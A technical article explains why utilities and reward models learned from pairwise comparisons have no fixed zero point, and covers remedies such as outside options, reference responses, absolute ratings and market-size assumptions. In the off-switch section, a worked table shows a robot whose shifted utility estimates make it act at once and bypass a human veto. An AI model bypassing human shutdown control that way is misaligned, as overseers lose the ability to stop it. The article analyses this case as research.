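# Fixing the Zero Point of a Learned Utility with Outside Options, Reference Alternatives and Absolute Labels

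## What comparisons leave undetermined

Utility is a number for how much a chooser values an alternative. Nobody can observe it directly, so economists, psychologists and statisticians estimate it from choices, such as which cereal a shopper bought, whether a commuter drove or took the bus, or which of two health states a survey respondent would rather live in. AI developers do something similar when they train a reward model, which learns from human or AI judgments to score a response to a prompt. They show a rater two responses, record which one the rater prefers, and fit scores that make those preferences likely.

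Choices like these depend only on differences in utility. If the utility of every alternative rose by the same amount, the chooser would make the same choices. A utility function estimated from them therefore has no fixed zero point, because adding a constant to every value fits the data equally well. This is often harmless, but it matters when someone wants to know whether an alternative is good rather than just better than another. Several fields have developed ways to set the zero point.

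### Three models of choice

Most of this work starts from the random utility model, in which the chooser picks the alternative with the highest sum of utility and random noise:

$$U_i = u_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $u_i$ is the utility of alternative $i$, $\varepsilon_i$ is the noise, and the chooser takes the alternative with the largest $U$. The noise represents whatever the analyst cannot determine. In *Discrete Choice Modeling*, Betancourt (2026) includes inconsistent preferences and unreliable elicitation among its sources. Betancourt also warns that the utilities themselves can change with context, so people's survey answers may not match what they buy.

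To get probabilities out of this, the analyst has to assume something about the noise. The usual assumption is that the noise terms are independent draws from one Gumbel distribution, a single-peaked curve with a longer tail on the high side. With two alternatives on offer, the result is the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{e^{u_i}}{e^{u_i}+e^{u_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_i-u_j)}}$$

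In the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of preferring $i$ to $j$ equal $u_i - u_j$. A gap of 0 means an even split, a gap of 1 means the better item wins 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means it wins 88% of the time. Ernst Zermelo published the model in 1928 in work on chess, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952, according to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023). The main alternative, the Thurstone–Mosteller model, replaces the logistic curve with a normal one, and in practice the two usually give very similar fits.

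Multinomial logit extends the Bradley–Terry model to a choice among any number of alternatives. For a set $S$ of alternatives on offer,

$$P(i \text{ from } S) = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_{k \in S} e^{u_k}}$$

Dividing the probability of $i$ by the probability of $j$ cancels the sum in the denominator and leaves $e^{u_i-u_j}$, so the odds between two alternatives do not depend on what else is in $S$. This property is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce took a version of it as an axiom, and Hamilton and colleagues show in a few lines that the multinomial logit formula follows from it.

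The assumption is convenient but in some cases plainly wrong. Betancourt works through the standard counterexample. Suppose half of commuters drive and half take a blue bus, and the bus company adds a second bus that is identical except that it is red. Under the assumption, the odds between car and blue bus stay at one to one. The odds between the two buses are also one to one, so multinomial logit predicts a third of commuters for each option. The share who drive falls from a half to a third, when we would expect it to stay at a half and the two buses to split the rest. Betancourt notes that data from a single fixed set of alternatives cannot reveal the mistake, because it appears only when the set changes. This matters for fixing the zero point because a common method is to add an alternative to the set.

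### The same constant everywhere

Suppose an analyst adds a constant $c$ to every utility. Each term $e^{u_i}$ becomes $e^{c}e^{u_i}$. The factor $e^{c}$ now stands in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, and it cancels. Here are three items, first with scores 2, 1 and 0 and then with 5 added to each:

| Item | Score | $e^{\text{score}}$ | Probability | Score + 5 | $e^{\text{score}+5}$ | Probability |
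|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 7.39 | 66.5% | 7 | 1,096.6 | 66.5% |
| B | 1 | 2.72 | 24.5% | 6 | 403.4 | 24.5% |
| C | 0 | 1.00 | 9.0% | 5 | 148.4 | 9.0% |

Both sets of scores also predict that A beats B 73% of the time and beats C 88% of the time.

This might look like a quirk of the exponential function, but it holds for random utility models in general. A chooser takes $i$ over $j$ when $\varepsilon_j - \varepsilon_i$ is smaller than $u_i - u_j$, and a constant that appears in both utilities disappears from that difference. The derivation in *Static Discrete Choice Models* makes no use of the noise distribution at all. Nor is it a problem of small samples. Betancourt points out that even someone who knew every choice probability exactly could recover the utilities only up to a common shift. For $n$ items, comparisons can determine at most $n-1$ numbers. (The unit of the scale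 is a separate matter, set here by the size of the noise.)

### One constant per prompt

Reward models have the same problem many times over. A reward model gives a score $r(x,y)$ to a response $y$ to a prompt $x$. In the standard recipe, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lays out, each training example consists of one prompt, a response $y^+$ that the rater chose and a response $y^-$ that the rater rejected. Training makes the Bradley–Terry probability of those choices as high as possible, which means making this loss small on average:

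$$-\log \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-))}}$$

Both scores in the loss are for the same prompt, so the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. Replacing $r(x,y)$ with $r(x,y)+c(x)$, where $c$ is any function of the prompt, leaves the difference inside the loss unchanged. As Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) explain in *Poolwise*, the two reward models have the same loss and the same accuracy on pairs, and they rank the responses to any one prompt in the same order, but they can differ in which responses they score highest in a pool that mixes prompts.

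Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026) give a small example in *PerSPL*, a method for learning the preferences of individual users. A model scores the preferred and rejected responses 101 and 100 for one prompt, and 1 and 0 for another, so it gets both comparisons right. But if we pick a preferred response and a rejected response at random, each from either prompt, the preferred one scores higher in only three of the four combinations, because 1 is less than 100. The two comparisons don't show whether this is an error. Both responses to the first prompt may have been excellent and both responses to the second useless, in which case the scores are fine, or the gap of 100 may be an accident of training.

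The data can be viewed as a graph, with a dot for every item and a line between any two items that a rater has compared. If a chain of lines links every dot to every other, the graph is connected, and a single condition, such as fixing one score at zero, settles all the other scores (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*). If the graph falls into separate pieces, each piece has its own undetermined constant. *A General Pairwise Comparison Model for Extremely Sparse Networks* (2020) treats the case in which the graph is split because a random process picked too few pairs. With 1,000 items, this can happen when fewer than roughly 0.7% of all possible pairs are compared, and the remedy in that case is to compare more pairs.

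That fix does not work for a reward model. The dots are prompt–response pairs, and raters only compare responses to the same prompt, so by design the graph has at least one piece for every prompt. With 10,000 prompts and two responses to each, there are 20,000 scores, but the comparisons can determine only 10,000 independent differences, which leaves 10,000 constants free. With ten responses to each prompt, there are 100,000 scores and 90,000 independent differences, so 10,000 constants are still free, however many raters judge each pair. Comparisons between responses to different prompts would join the pieces, if raters could make sense of the question, but even a fully connected graph leaves one constant free.

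One objection to this count is that a reward model is a single function with shared parameters, so what it learns on one prompt affects its scores on others. *Ranking with Features* (2018) describes an algorithm that can recover the scores even when the comparison graph is disconnected, because its model derives the scores from features of the items. But the link between the disconnected pieces then comes from the assumed form of the model, and is only as reliable as that assumption. The link also has a gap where it is most needed, because any part of the score that depends on the prompt alone cancels out of every comparison, and no comparison can determine how large that part should be.

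A trained network still puts each prompt at some level, which depends on the network's architecture, its starting weights and whatever else happened in training. This level may track quality to some extent, and Modrzejewski and Radzikowski find evidence that it does in released reward models, but comparisons alone cannot guarantee it. With ratings, $c(x)$ is no longer free. If the loss penalizes the squared gap between a response's score and the rating a person gave it, moving all of a prompt's scores away from its ratings increases the loss.

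### Normalizations and anchors

To report a list of scores, an analyst has to pick a value for the constant. This choice, called a normalization, is a convention and carries no information about the world. Two normalizations are common. The first makes the scores sum to zero, as Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026) do when ranking students' work from assessors' pairwise judgments in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*. The second, which Betancourt uses, sets one alternative to zero and measures the others from there. For the three items in the table, the first gives 1, 0 and −1, and the second gives 2, 1 and 0 if C is the reference, or 0, −1 and −2 if A is.

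There can be good technical reasons to prefer one normalization. Fang and colleagues pass on a recommendation for the sum-to-zero rule because it minimizes the variance of the estimates. Xu and colleagues add a mild penalty that pulls the average score of each compared pair towards zero. This turns their example scores for two prompts, (101, 100) and (1, 0), into roughly (0.5, −0.5) for each, and they report that the penalty lets their method benefit from extra, unlabeled responses. But the normalization still treats the two prompts as if their responses were equally good on average, a judgment the raters never made.

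The sign of a normalized score therefore means very little. Adding a fourth item with a score of 5 to the items scored 2, 1 and 0, then making the scores sum to zero again, lowers item A from 1 to 0 even though nobody has changed their mind about it. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) uses a real data set of 935 campaign advertisements from the 2008 US Senate races, with 9,489 judgments about which of two ads was more negative. Centering the scores puts some of the ads below zero, but all of those could still be attacks, only milder ones.

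An anchor is an alternative or judgment with a meaning of its own that the analyst uses to set the zero. In the algebra it can look exactly like a normalization, since both set one score to zero, but they differ in what is given the zero. For the Senate data, an advertisement that everyone agrees is neutral would be an anchor, while setting a randomly drawn ad to zero would be only a normalization.

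Suppose a guest hates both liver and cold porridge, but hates the porridge a little less. If the guest is repeatedly offered only those two dishes and takes the porridge 73% of the time, the gap in utility is 1. The sum-to-zero rule then gives the porridge a score of +0.5, which looks like mild approval. A guest who likes both dishes, and likes the porridge a little more, would produce the same 73% and the same +0.5.

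Suppose both guests can now skip the meal, and skipping has a utility of zero. If the first guest's utilities are −2 for porridge and −3 for liver, then under multinomial logit this guest skips 84% of the time, takes the porridge 11% of the time and takes the liver 4% of the time. If the second guest's utilities are 3 and 2, this guest skips 4% of the time, takes the porridge 71% of the time and takes the liver 26% of the time. The odds of choosing porridge over liver are about 2.7 to one for both guests, as the independence of irrelevant alternatives requires, so only the rate of skipping shows whether a guest likes the food.

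The outside option is the alternative of taking none of the items on offer, such as skipping the meal. Economists rely on it to estimate demand, and choice surveys include it as "none of these". Health valuation usually sets zero at death. Bundles and lotteries can locate zero without giving people the option to refuse. For example, under certain assumptions, someone who prefers A and B together to A alone values B above zero. For language models, developers can let raters reject every response, subtract the score of a reference response to the same prompt, or ask raters whether a response is acceptable. These methods can set different zeros, because a response can beat the reference and still be unacceptable to every rater.

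## Which uses of a learned utility need a zero

To test whether a decision depends on the zero point, one can add a constant to the utility of every alternative that the comparisons covered and make the decision again. If the decision changes, it depended on a number that the data could not determine. Reward models also need a test that adds a different constant for each prompt, because their training data leave one constant undetermined per prompt.

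*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives the general form of this test. Data are sufficient for a use if any two reward functions that would produce the same data also give the same result in that use. The paper adds that an ambiguity in the data carries over to everything computed from them. Rescaling or recentering the scores therefore cannot recover a missing zero, and recovering it requires different data or an extra assumption.

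| Use | Same constant for everything | Separate constant for each prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking responses to one prompt | No change | No change |
| Picking the best of N responses | No change | No change |
| Training with a penalty for leaving the starting policy | No change | No change |
| Keeping the top 30% of a pool that mixes prompts | No change | Can change |
| Accepting a response, or ending a search, at a fixed score | Can change | Can change |
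| Acting rather than doing nothing, if the data never covered doing nothing | Can change | Can change |
| Multiplying scores together | Can change | Can change |

### Ranking, best-of-N and penalized training

Best-of-N sampling generates N responses to a prompt with a language model and selects the one that a reward model scores highest. The selection depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same if we add a constant to every score or apply any other transformation that preserves the order, such as replacing each score $r$ with $e^r$. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) concludes that a reward model for this purpose need not follow the Bradley–Terry model.

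Penalized training is less obvious, because its result depends on the size of the gaps between scores as well as their order. Developers train a language model to produce responses with high scores, and subtract a penalty when it moves away from its starting policy, meaning the probabilities with which it originally gave each response. Call the starting policy $\pi_0$ and the new one $\pi$. For each prompt, training tries to maximize

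$$\sum_y \pi(y|x)\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y|x) \log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}$$

The first sum is the expected score. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive the best policy by defining

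$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\pi_0(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_0(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving this for $r$ and substituting the result into the objective turns it into

$$\beta \log Z(x) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y|x) \log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi^*(y|x)}$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The second sum is again a divergence, so it reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi = \pi^*$. The best policy is therefore proportional to the starting probability times $e^{r/\beta}$.

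Now add $c(x)$ to every score for the prompt. Each $e^{r/\beta}$ gains a factor of $e^{c(x)/\beta}$, $Z(x)$ gains the same factor, and the two cancel. Suppose the starting policy gives response A 20% of the time and B 80% of the time, with scores of 2 and 0 and $\beta = 1$. The weights are $0.2 \times 7.39 = 1.48$ and $0.8 \times 1 = 0.8$, so the best policy gives A 65% of the time. With scores of 7 and 5 the weights are 219.3 and 118.7, and A still gets 65%. (Doubling the scores would change the result, because it has the same effect as halving $\beta$.)

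This result describes the optimum, which real training only approximates. Rafailov and colleagues mention that developers often normalize the scores to average zero for each prompt, to reduce variance. The derivation also treats the whole response as a single choice. When rewards add up over time and the policy affects how long they continue, adding a constant to each reward can change which policy is best.

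Rafailov and colleagues' direct preference optimization relies on the same cancellation. It trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, using $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_0)$ as the score. The score is zero when training has left a response's probability unchanged, but this zero is only a normalization. A bad response can get a positive score because training made it more likely than before when the alternatives were worse.

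### Accepting a response and stopping a search

Suppose a developer shows users a response only if its score is above zero. If the scores are 2, 1 and 0, two responses pass. Subtracting 3 from every score fits the comparisons equally well, but then no response passes. Best-of-N sampling doesn't need a zero because it always returns the highest-scoring candidate, even when every candidate is bad. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, allow for refusal by learning a separate rejection threshold for each prompt from raters who may turn down every response.

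Whether stopping a search requires a zero depends on the stopping rule. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, study when to stop generating responses if each one has a cost. They build on a rule that the economist Martin Weitzman published in the 1970s. The rule stops the search once the best score so far reaches a threshold $\tau$, chosen so that the expected gain over $\tau$ from one more draw equals the cost of that draw.

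Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 10 and each draw subtracts 0.2 from the payoff. The expected gain above $\tau$ from one more draw is $(10-\tau)^2/20$, which equals 0.2 at Weitzman's threshold, $\tau = 8$. A fifth of draws reach 8, so the search takes five draws on average. Adding 5 to every score moves the range to 5–15 and the threshold to 13, and the search still takes five draws on average. A developer who had fixed the threshold at 8 would now stop after 1.4 draws on average, since 70% of responses score at least 8.

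Weitzman's threshold moves with the scores because it depends only on comparisons between responses. If the searcher can also leave with nothing, the zero matters again. With scores between −10 and 0, the threshold is −2, so a searcher who could leave with zero should not start searching.

Kalayci and colleagues found that median scores varied widely across 100 prompts even under one reward model, so a fixed threshold would be too strict for some prompts and too lax for others. They therefore estimate the 99th percentile of the scores for each prompt and measure every response against it. A response at or above this benchmark gets an "acceptance rate" of 1, and a response one point below it gets 0.54. Adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores doesn't change these rates, because the formula uses only the distance to the benchmark. For target rates of 0.75 and above, the method matched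 best-of-N sampling with 15–35% fewer responses.

The name of this measure implies more than the data can support. Kalayci and colleagues describe it as approximating the chance that a user accepts the response, but if a model can write only useless answers to a prompt, the best 1% of them still get a rate of 1. The method can show when further search would waste money, but not whether the result is good enough to use.

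### Acting or being switched off

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that tries to maximize a human's utility without knowing it exactly. The robot can act without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The action gives the human a utility of $U_a$, and either way of switching the robot off gives zero.

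A rational human allows the action when $U_a$ is positive and presses the switch when it is negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for such a human to decide is never worse than the robot's other options. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks $U_a$ could be either positive or negative, because the human's decision then prevents a bad action. They also consider a human who makes mistakes and allows the action with probability $1/(1+e^{-U_a/t})$, where a larger $t$ means more mistakes.

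Suppose the robot puts a 70% chance on $U_a = 3$ and a 30% chance on $U_a = -4$, and $t = 2$. The first row of this table gives the expected utility of each option. The other rows repeat the calculation after a constant has shifted the robot's estimates of $U_a$:

| Constant added to $U_a$ | Act at once | Propose and wait | Switch itself off | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 1.57 | 0 | Wait |
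| +5 | 5.90 | 5.69 | 0 | Act at once |
| −5 | −4.10 | −0.41 | 0 | Switch itself off |

If the robot had learned its estimates only from comparisons between actions, all three rows would fit the data equally well. In the second row, the robot is sure the action is good, so it treats any human veto as a mistake and bypasses it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues can set the value of being switched off to zero without loss of generality, because adding the same constant to every outcome, including being switched off, changes nothing. A constant that raises the value of the actions but not of the off state is a problem. The remedy is to include the off state, or doing nothing, among the alternatives the human compares.

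In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), a robot learns from the human's preferences and decides whether to replace the status quo, for example the best risotto recipe the human knows, with a new recipe. Doing nothing keeps the status quo, which has a learned utility like any other recipe, so a constant added to the utility function raises both recipes' utilities equally and cancels when the robot compares them.

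The zero matters again when Benavoli and colleagues add a cost for the human's messages to the robot. They point out that a utility learned from comparisons has no absolute scale, so they set the cost as a fraction of the status quo's absolute utility. But that utility also depends on the constant. If the fraction is 10% and the status quo is worth 1, each unit of message costs 0.1. Adding 5 to every recipe's utility raises the cost to 0.6, while the gaps between recipes stay the same. A cost set as a fraction of the gap between two particular recipes would not change when a constant is added.

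### Scores from different prompts

A developer who wants to keep the best 30% of a data set has to compare responses to different prompts, so each prompt's separate constant matters.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this on 378 prompts, each with four responses that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. The top 30% by raw score had an average rating of 3.20 to 3.33 across six reward models, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. They then generated separate responses to each prompt and subtracted the average score of those responses from the scores for that prompt. This cannot change the ranking within a prompt, but it lowered the average rating of the selected responses for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The drop was 0.15 to 0.33 for the three models trained on pairwise preferences, so the average level of these models' scores for a prompt carried information about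 quality.

It also reflected other things. On a second data set, average human ratings hardly differed between prompts, but differences between prompts accounted for an estimated 34–64% of the variation in the models' scores. Thresholds also did not transfer between data sets. For five of the six models, a threshold that kept 30% of responses on half of the first data set kept 46–60% on the second data set.

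Absolute ratings can teach a model where each prompt's responses fall on a shared scale. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained one set of small models on ratings and another only on the differences between ratings within a prompt. At the larger of two sizes, the second set ranked responses to the same prompt slightly better (76.1% of pairs correct, against 75.3%), but the responses it selected were rated 0.12 points lower. Standard benchmarks compare responses within a prompt, so they would have scored the second set higher even though it was worse at selecting responses.

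Users' reactions are another source of absolute labels. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort users' follow-up messages into levels of satisfaction, then trained a reward model on 186,000 responses labeled this way. They report that its scores are more consistent across conversations and better predict whether a user will react well. In Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's test, the responses it selected had an average rating of 3.24, within the range of the other models.

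Sun and colleagues directly compare responses to different prompts. They prove that, under certain assumptions about the reward function and the network, a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on enough comparisons recovers the true reward up to an additive constant. Their theory does not require the two responses to share a prompt. They also argue that comparisons across prompts produce fewer labeling errors, because responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality than responses to the same prompt, which are often about equally good, and larger differences are easier to judge.

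Their experiments support this second argument. With 40,000 comparisons per reward model, cross-prompt pairs gave better results than same-prompt pairs, and the advantage was largest when responses to the same prompt were similar in quality. But the annotators were other reward models, which can score any response to any prompt. People may not be able to judge whether a poem answers its prompt better than a proof answers a different one, and they may not agree with each other. Sun and colleagues also measured success by best-of-N sampling, which doesn't depend on each prompt's constant, so the results do not show that the learned levels are right. Even perfect cross-prompt comparisons would leave one constant free, so a developer could not use them to determine which responses are acceptable.

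### Multiplying people's utilities

When a decision affects several people, each person's utility has its own free additive constant. Changing one person's constant shifts the sum of the utilities equally for every option, so the ranking by sum stays the same, but the ranking by product can change.

The Nash product, from John Nash's 1950 work on bargaining, multiplies people's utilities and picks the option with the highest result. It favors options that leave nobody with very little. Suppose option A gives two people utilities of 3 and 3, and option B gives them 1 and 6:

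| | Option A | Product | Option B | Product | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | (3, 3) | 9 | (1, 6) | 6 | A |
| First person's scores + 5 | (8, 3) | 24 | (6, 6) | 36 | B |

The choice flips even though nobody's preferences have changed. Choosing the option whose worst-off person has the highest score has the same problem. That rule picks A at first, when the lowest scores are 3 for A and 1 for B, and then picks B, when they are 3 for A and 6 for B.

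Bargaining theory fixes the zero with the disagreement outcome, which is what each person gets if they fail to agree. Nash's solution picks the option with the largest product of gains over that outcome, $(u_1-d_1)(u_2-d_2)$, from those that leave neither person worse off than disagreement. Without this condition, losses of 2 and 4 would score 8, the same as gains of 2 and 4. If the first person's scores all rise by 5, $d_1$ rises by 5 as well, and the choice stays the same. The original numbers favor A if disagreement is worth zero to both people. If it is worth −5 to the first person, the gains are (8, 3) for A and (6, 6) for B, and B wins. Adding 5 to that person's scores for A and B while leaving $d_1$ at zero has the same effect as assuming that disagreement would be worse for them by 5.

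## The outside good in demand estimation

Economists often estimate demand from sales records, which show how many units of each brand a city bought in a week and at what price. They use the estimates to predict what would happen if a firm raised a price, bought a rival or launched a new product. The records contain only purchases, so economists add an outside option, called the outside good, to represent buying nothing. They set its mean utility, the average over all potential buyers, to zero. A product's mean utility then measures its value relative to buying nothing.

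Without the outside good, total sales in the model would stay the same even if all prices rose. Suppose brand A sells 200 units, brand B sells 100, and each extra dollar lowers a product's utility by 1. If both prices rise by 50 cents, both utilities fall by 0.5. The difference between them is unchanged, so multinomial logit still predicts sales of 200 and 100. With the outside good included, its utility stays at zero while the other two fall, so the model predicts that some buyers will purchase neither brand. Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes (1995), in *Automobile Prices in Market Equilibrium*, say that this alternative lets them model the total demand for cars as a function of prices.

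### Recovering utilities from market shares

Let $s_j$ be the share of potential buyers who take product $j$, $s_0$ the share who take nothing, and $\delta_j$ the mean utility of product $j$. The noise in the random utility model now stands for differences in taste between buyers. Multinomial logit gives

$$s_j = \frac{e^{\delta_j}}{1+\sum_k e^{\delta_k}}, \qquad s_0 = \frac{1}{1+\sum_k e^{\delta_k}}$$

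where the 1 is $e^0$, the term for the outside good. Dividing the first share by the second cancels the denominator, and taking logarithms leaves

$$\ln s_j - \ln s_0 = \delta_j$$

Berry (1994), in *Estimating Discrete-Choice Models of Product Differentiation*, proposed estimating demand by inverting the market shares in this way. The advantage is in what an analyst can do next. Mean utility depends on the features $x_j$ that the analyst can see, the price $p_j$, and a remainder $\xi_j$ for qualities that buyers notice but the data omit:

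$$\delta_j = \beta x_j - \alpha p_j + \xi_j$$

Firms tend to charge more for products with a high $\xi_j$, so a simple comparison of prices and sales makes buyers look less sensitive to price than they are. After the inversion, $\xi_j$ is an additive error in a linear equation, so the analyst can use a standard remedy, an instrument. An instrument is a variable that moves prices without affecting how much people like the product, such as the cost of raw sugar for soft drinks.

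Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes extended the method to buyers with different tastes. In plain logit, substitution between products depends only on their market shares. If a cheap Yugo and an expensive Mercedes sold equally well, a rise in the price of a BMW would, in this model, send equal numbers of buyers to each. This is the bus problem again. Berry and colleagues address it by letting the weight on each feature vary from buyer to buyer, so people who give up the BMW tend to switch to similar cars. Economists call these varying weights random coefficients.

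The shares no longer have a simple formula, but a computer can still recover each $\delta_j$ from them. It starts from a guess at each $\delta_j$, simulates many buyers to predict the shares, adds $\ln(\text{observed share}) - \ln(\text{predicted share})$ to each $\delta_j$, and repeats until the predicted and observed shares match. The outside good is held at zero throughout, and for any given spread of tastes there is exactly one solution. Berry and colleagues applied the method to essentially every car model sold in the United States over twenty years.

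### Nobody counts the non-buyers

The inversion needs $s_0$, which depends on how many people could have bought something and didn't. A choice survey can record refusals, but a sales record can't. The analyst usually assumes a market size $M$ and treats everyone who did not buy as having chosen the outside good. If product $j$ sells $N_j$ units and all products together sell $N$, the formula becomes

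$$\delta_j = \ln N_j - \ln(M-N)$$

For brands A and B, with sales of 200 and 100, three guesses at the market size give these results:

| Assumed market size | Non-buyers | Utility of A | Utility of B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 100 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 500 | 200 | 0 | −0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 700 | −1.25 | −1.95 | 0.69 |

The sales figures determine the difference in utility between the brands, but the level depends on the analyst's guess at the number of potential buyers. Depending on that guess, Brand A can be better than, equal to or worse than buying nothing. A positive utility in this formula means only that more people chose the product than chose to buy nothing. A negative utility does not mean that buyers dislike the product, since even in the market of 1,000, 200 people preferred A to keeping their money.

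Researchers usually set the market size by multiplying the population by a constant. For cars, Berry and colleagues used the number of US households. Soft drinks are harder because people can buy several in a week, so the constant has to be the most a person might drink. *Identification and Estimation of Market Size in Discrete Choice Demand Models* (Zhang, 2023) lists some of the values in use. One study of Brazil assumed six liters a week per household, or about 17 servings of 12 ounces. Others used average consumption of all non-alcoholic drinks per person, which came to 17.5 servings in one study and 32 in another. The second figure is higher partly because it includes milk. For flights between two cities, potential buyers could be the people who already travel between them by other means, or everyone who lives in either city.

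Researchers seldom scrutinize these guesses. Bugni, Horowitz and Zhang (2026), in *Demand estimation without knowledge of outside good shares*, cite a survey of 29 papers in leading economics journals that used the method of Berry and colleagues. Of these, 24 relied on ad hoc assumptions about the market size or the outside good, and only five checked whether their results were robust to those assumptions.

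### When the error stays in the constant

With plain logit and data from a single market, a wrong market size changes every $\delta_j$ by the same amount. The constant term in $\beta x_j$ absorbs the change. The price coefficient $\alpha$ comes from differences between products, so it stays the same.

Zhang writes that elasticities are unaffected in this case as well. An elasticity is the percentage change in sales for a 1% change in price. But the logit formulas that Bugni and colleagues give for elasticities and substitution contain market shares, which depend on the market size even when $\alpha$ does not. The own-price elasticity is $-\alpha p_j(1-s_j)$, and the fraction of product $j$'s lost buyers who switch to product $k$, called the diversion ratio, is $s_k/(1-s_j)$. With $\alpha = 1$ and A's price at $2, the two larger market sizes give different predictions:

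| Prediction | Market of 500 | Market of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Own-price elasticity of A | −1.2 | −1.6 |
| Share of A's lost buyers who switch to B | 33% | 12.5% |
| Total sales after both prices rise by 50 cents (now 300) | 238 | 206 |

The diversion ratio matters for mergers because it determines how many buyers a merged firm keeps when it raises a price. A firm that sells only A loses every buyer who leaves when it raises A's price. If it also owns B, it keeps a third of them in the smaller market but only an eighth in the larger one, so it has less reason to raise A's price in the larger market. An analyst who overstates the market size will tend to understate how much a merger would raise prices.

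With several markets, the error can also affect $\alpha$. Suppose two otherwise identical cities each have 500 potential buyers for a single product. The first buys 300 units at $1, and the second buys 200 units at $2. The utilities are 0.41 and −0.41, so each extra dollar of price lowers utility by 0.81. If the analyst assumes 1,000 potential buyers in each city, the utilities become −0.85 and −1.39, and an extra dollar appears to lower utility by only 0.54. The assumption adds 500 non-buyers to each city, but the first had 200 and the second had 300, and because the inversion uses logarithms, the equal additions shift utility by different amounts. Zhang derives the general result for plain logit that assuming too large a market makes buyers look less sensitive to price.

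If each market sells several products, estimating a separate constant for every market is a simple remedy for plain logit. Huang and Rojas (2013), in *The Outside Good Bias in Logit Models of Demand with Aggregate Data*, proposed a correction for simpler versions of the model. According to Bugni and colleagues, it uses these market constants and can also recover the size of the outside option if the market size is the same everywhere. The market constants alone give the right $\alpha$ but do not determine the zero. They also absorb the effect of anything that varies only between markets, such as local income.

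In a longer paper, Huang and Rojas (2014), in *Eliminating the Outside Good Bias in Logit Models of Demand*, treat the market size as an unobserved quantity in models with and without random coefficients. They compare three corrections:

- a constant for each market, which they prefer when there are many products relative to the number of markets
- a linear function of product characteristics that stands in for the unknown market size
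- a regression on demeaned data, meaning data from which they have subtracted averages

The second and third methods suit data with too many markets to give each its own constant. In simulations and in data on cars and breakfast cereals, all three methods removed the bias about equally well.

Zhang disagrees about random coefficients because, when tastes vary, a wrong market size shifts the utilities of different products by different amounts, and no single constant per market can correct for that. In the example of brands A and B, suppose half of all potential buyers would never consider B. To match sales of 200 and 100 in a market of 500, A needs a utility of 0 and B needs 0.29 among the people who would consider it. In a market of 1,000, the values are −1.25 and −1.13. B's lead over A falls from 0.29 to 0.12, so the assumed number of non-buyers affects the comparison between the products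 as well as the level of their utilities. Zhang adds that Huang and Rojas's method requires market size to enter as a separate additive term, which it does not in the model of Berry and colleagues. Their corrections may still work well as approximations, as their simulations suggest, but the error cancels exactly only in plain logit.

### Estimating the market size from substitution

Zhang proves that, under certain assumptions, an analyst can work out the market size from the sales data themselves. Suppose A has 200 buyers, and a slight rise in B's price loses B 18 buyers. In plain logit, those 18 divide between A and the outside good in proportion to the number of people already choosing each. If A gains 9 and total sales fall by 9, there must be 200 non-buyers, the same as the number of A's buyers. If A gains 4 and total sales fall by 14, there must be 700. The analyst observes both A's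 gain and the fall in total sales, and so can calculate how many people buy nothing.

For the formal version, let $M_t$ be the population of market $t$ and suppose the true market size is $\gamma M_t$, where $\gamma$ is unknown. Let $r_{jt}$ be product $j$'s share of actual sales and $W_t$ the population divided by total sales. Since buyers make up $1/(\gamma W_t)$ of the market, Berry's inversion becomes

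$$\ln r_{jt} = \ln(\gamma W_t - 1) + \delta_{jt}$$

Everything except $\gamma$ and the components of $\delta_{jt}$ is in the data. Because $\gamma$ is inside a logarithm with a quantity that varies between markets, it does not act as an additive constant, and the analyst can estimate it together with $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

The proof requires data from many markets and an instrument that changes total sales but is unrelated to unobserved quality. The instrument could be a soda tax or the combined characteristics of all products on sale. The proof also requires market size to follow the assumed formula. The formula here uses one value of $\gamma$ for every market, but Zhang also allows more flexible formulas with several population measures.

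The calculation above depends heavily on the logit assumption about substitution. If A and B are close substitutes, many of B's lost buyers will go to A however many non-buyers there are, and the calculation would underestimate the market's size. Random coefficients allow for this, but the analyst then needs more instruments and an assumed shape for the distribution of tastes to separate product similarity from market size. Zhang's result for this case is also weaker, because it rules out other solutions close to the true one but not those far away.

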